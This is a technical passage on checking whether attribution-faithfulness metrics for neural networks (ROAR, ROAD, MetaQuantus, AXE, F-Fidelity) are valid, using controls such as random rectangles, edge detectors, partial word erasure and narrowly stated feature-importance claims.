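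Changing the baseline value is more informative if the alternatives differ in kind. Replacing black with dark grey leaves most of the assumptions in place, but a blur or real values from other inputs may not. For text, Zhao and Aletras randomly set some of the numbers that represent each word to zero instead of deleting whole words. Words with higher attributions lose more of their numbers when measuring comprehensiveness and keep more when measuring sufficiency. If a verdict holds under both deletion and this partial erasure, it doesn't depend on removing words completely.

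The developer should include several kinds of bad explanation, because random numbers detect only the crudest failures. Random rectangles show whether the metric gives higher scores to compact shapes, and an edge detector shows whether it gives higher scores to outlines. An explanation of a differently trained model can show whether the metric depends on the model at all, but this control is less certain because two models trained on the same data may rely on many of the same features.

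Before looking at any scores, the developer could write: "The new method must beat Integrated Gradients in all three groups, with at least three of four baseline values where the baseline can vary, and must also beat the blurred version." This rule needs testing too, because it could be so strict that it rejects many real improvements or so loose that it accepts noise. To check whether it is too loose, the developer can apply it to pairs of equally smooth random attributions, where neither should often pass as better. Checking whether it is too strict requires pairs with a known order, such as the damaged explanations that Zheng and colleagues used.

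### Whether the checks stop the regress

For an ordinary neural network, none of these checks completely ends the regress in which every means of validation needs validating too. They replace the broad assumption that a metric measures faithfulness with narrower assumptions, some of which are much easier to test:

- A random rectangle contains no information about the model. This is true by construction.
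- A disturbance in MetaQuantus is small or large. The evaluator can check the predicted label.
- ROAD's blend hides the mask. The evaluator can train a network to look for the replaced pixels.
- No other feature is a close substitute for the one that AXE favours. The developer can measure how well the other features predict it.
- A retrained or fine-tuned model relies on the same features as the original. The developer can compare the two models' outputs, but models can give the same outputs for different reasons.

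Testing the last assumption is hardly easier than solving the original problem, because it requires knowing which features each model uses. The regress therefore continues for ROAR and F-Fidelity unless the model used in the test is also the one that needs explaining.

Showing that a metric is flawed is easier than showing that it is valid. When Hooker and colleagues found that gradients did no better than random rankings under ROAR, they concluded that gradients were poor explanations. The same result could have meant that ROAR was a poor metric. Comparing random pixels with random rectangles avoids this ambiguity. Both are equally uninformative about the model, so a large difference between their scores must come from the metric. Such a difference shows that the metric is biased, without requiring ground truth or a second metric.

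No matching test can establish that a metric is valid in general. A metric could handle random pixels, rectangles and edge detectors correctly and still favour another kind of wrong explanation that nobody has tested.

A developer can stop the regress by making a narrower claim. Testing the claim "These are the features that matter to the model" requires a definition of importance and a metric that measures it. The developer can avoid both by claiming instead that "replacing income with the median of the training data lowers this applicant's score more than replacing any other single feature with its median." The developer can test this claim directly and completely by running the model once for each feature.
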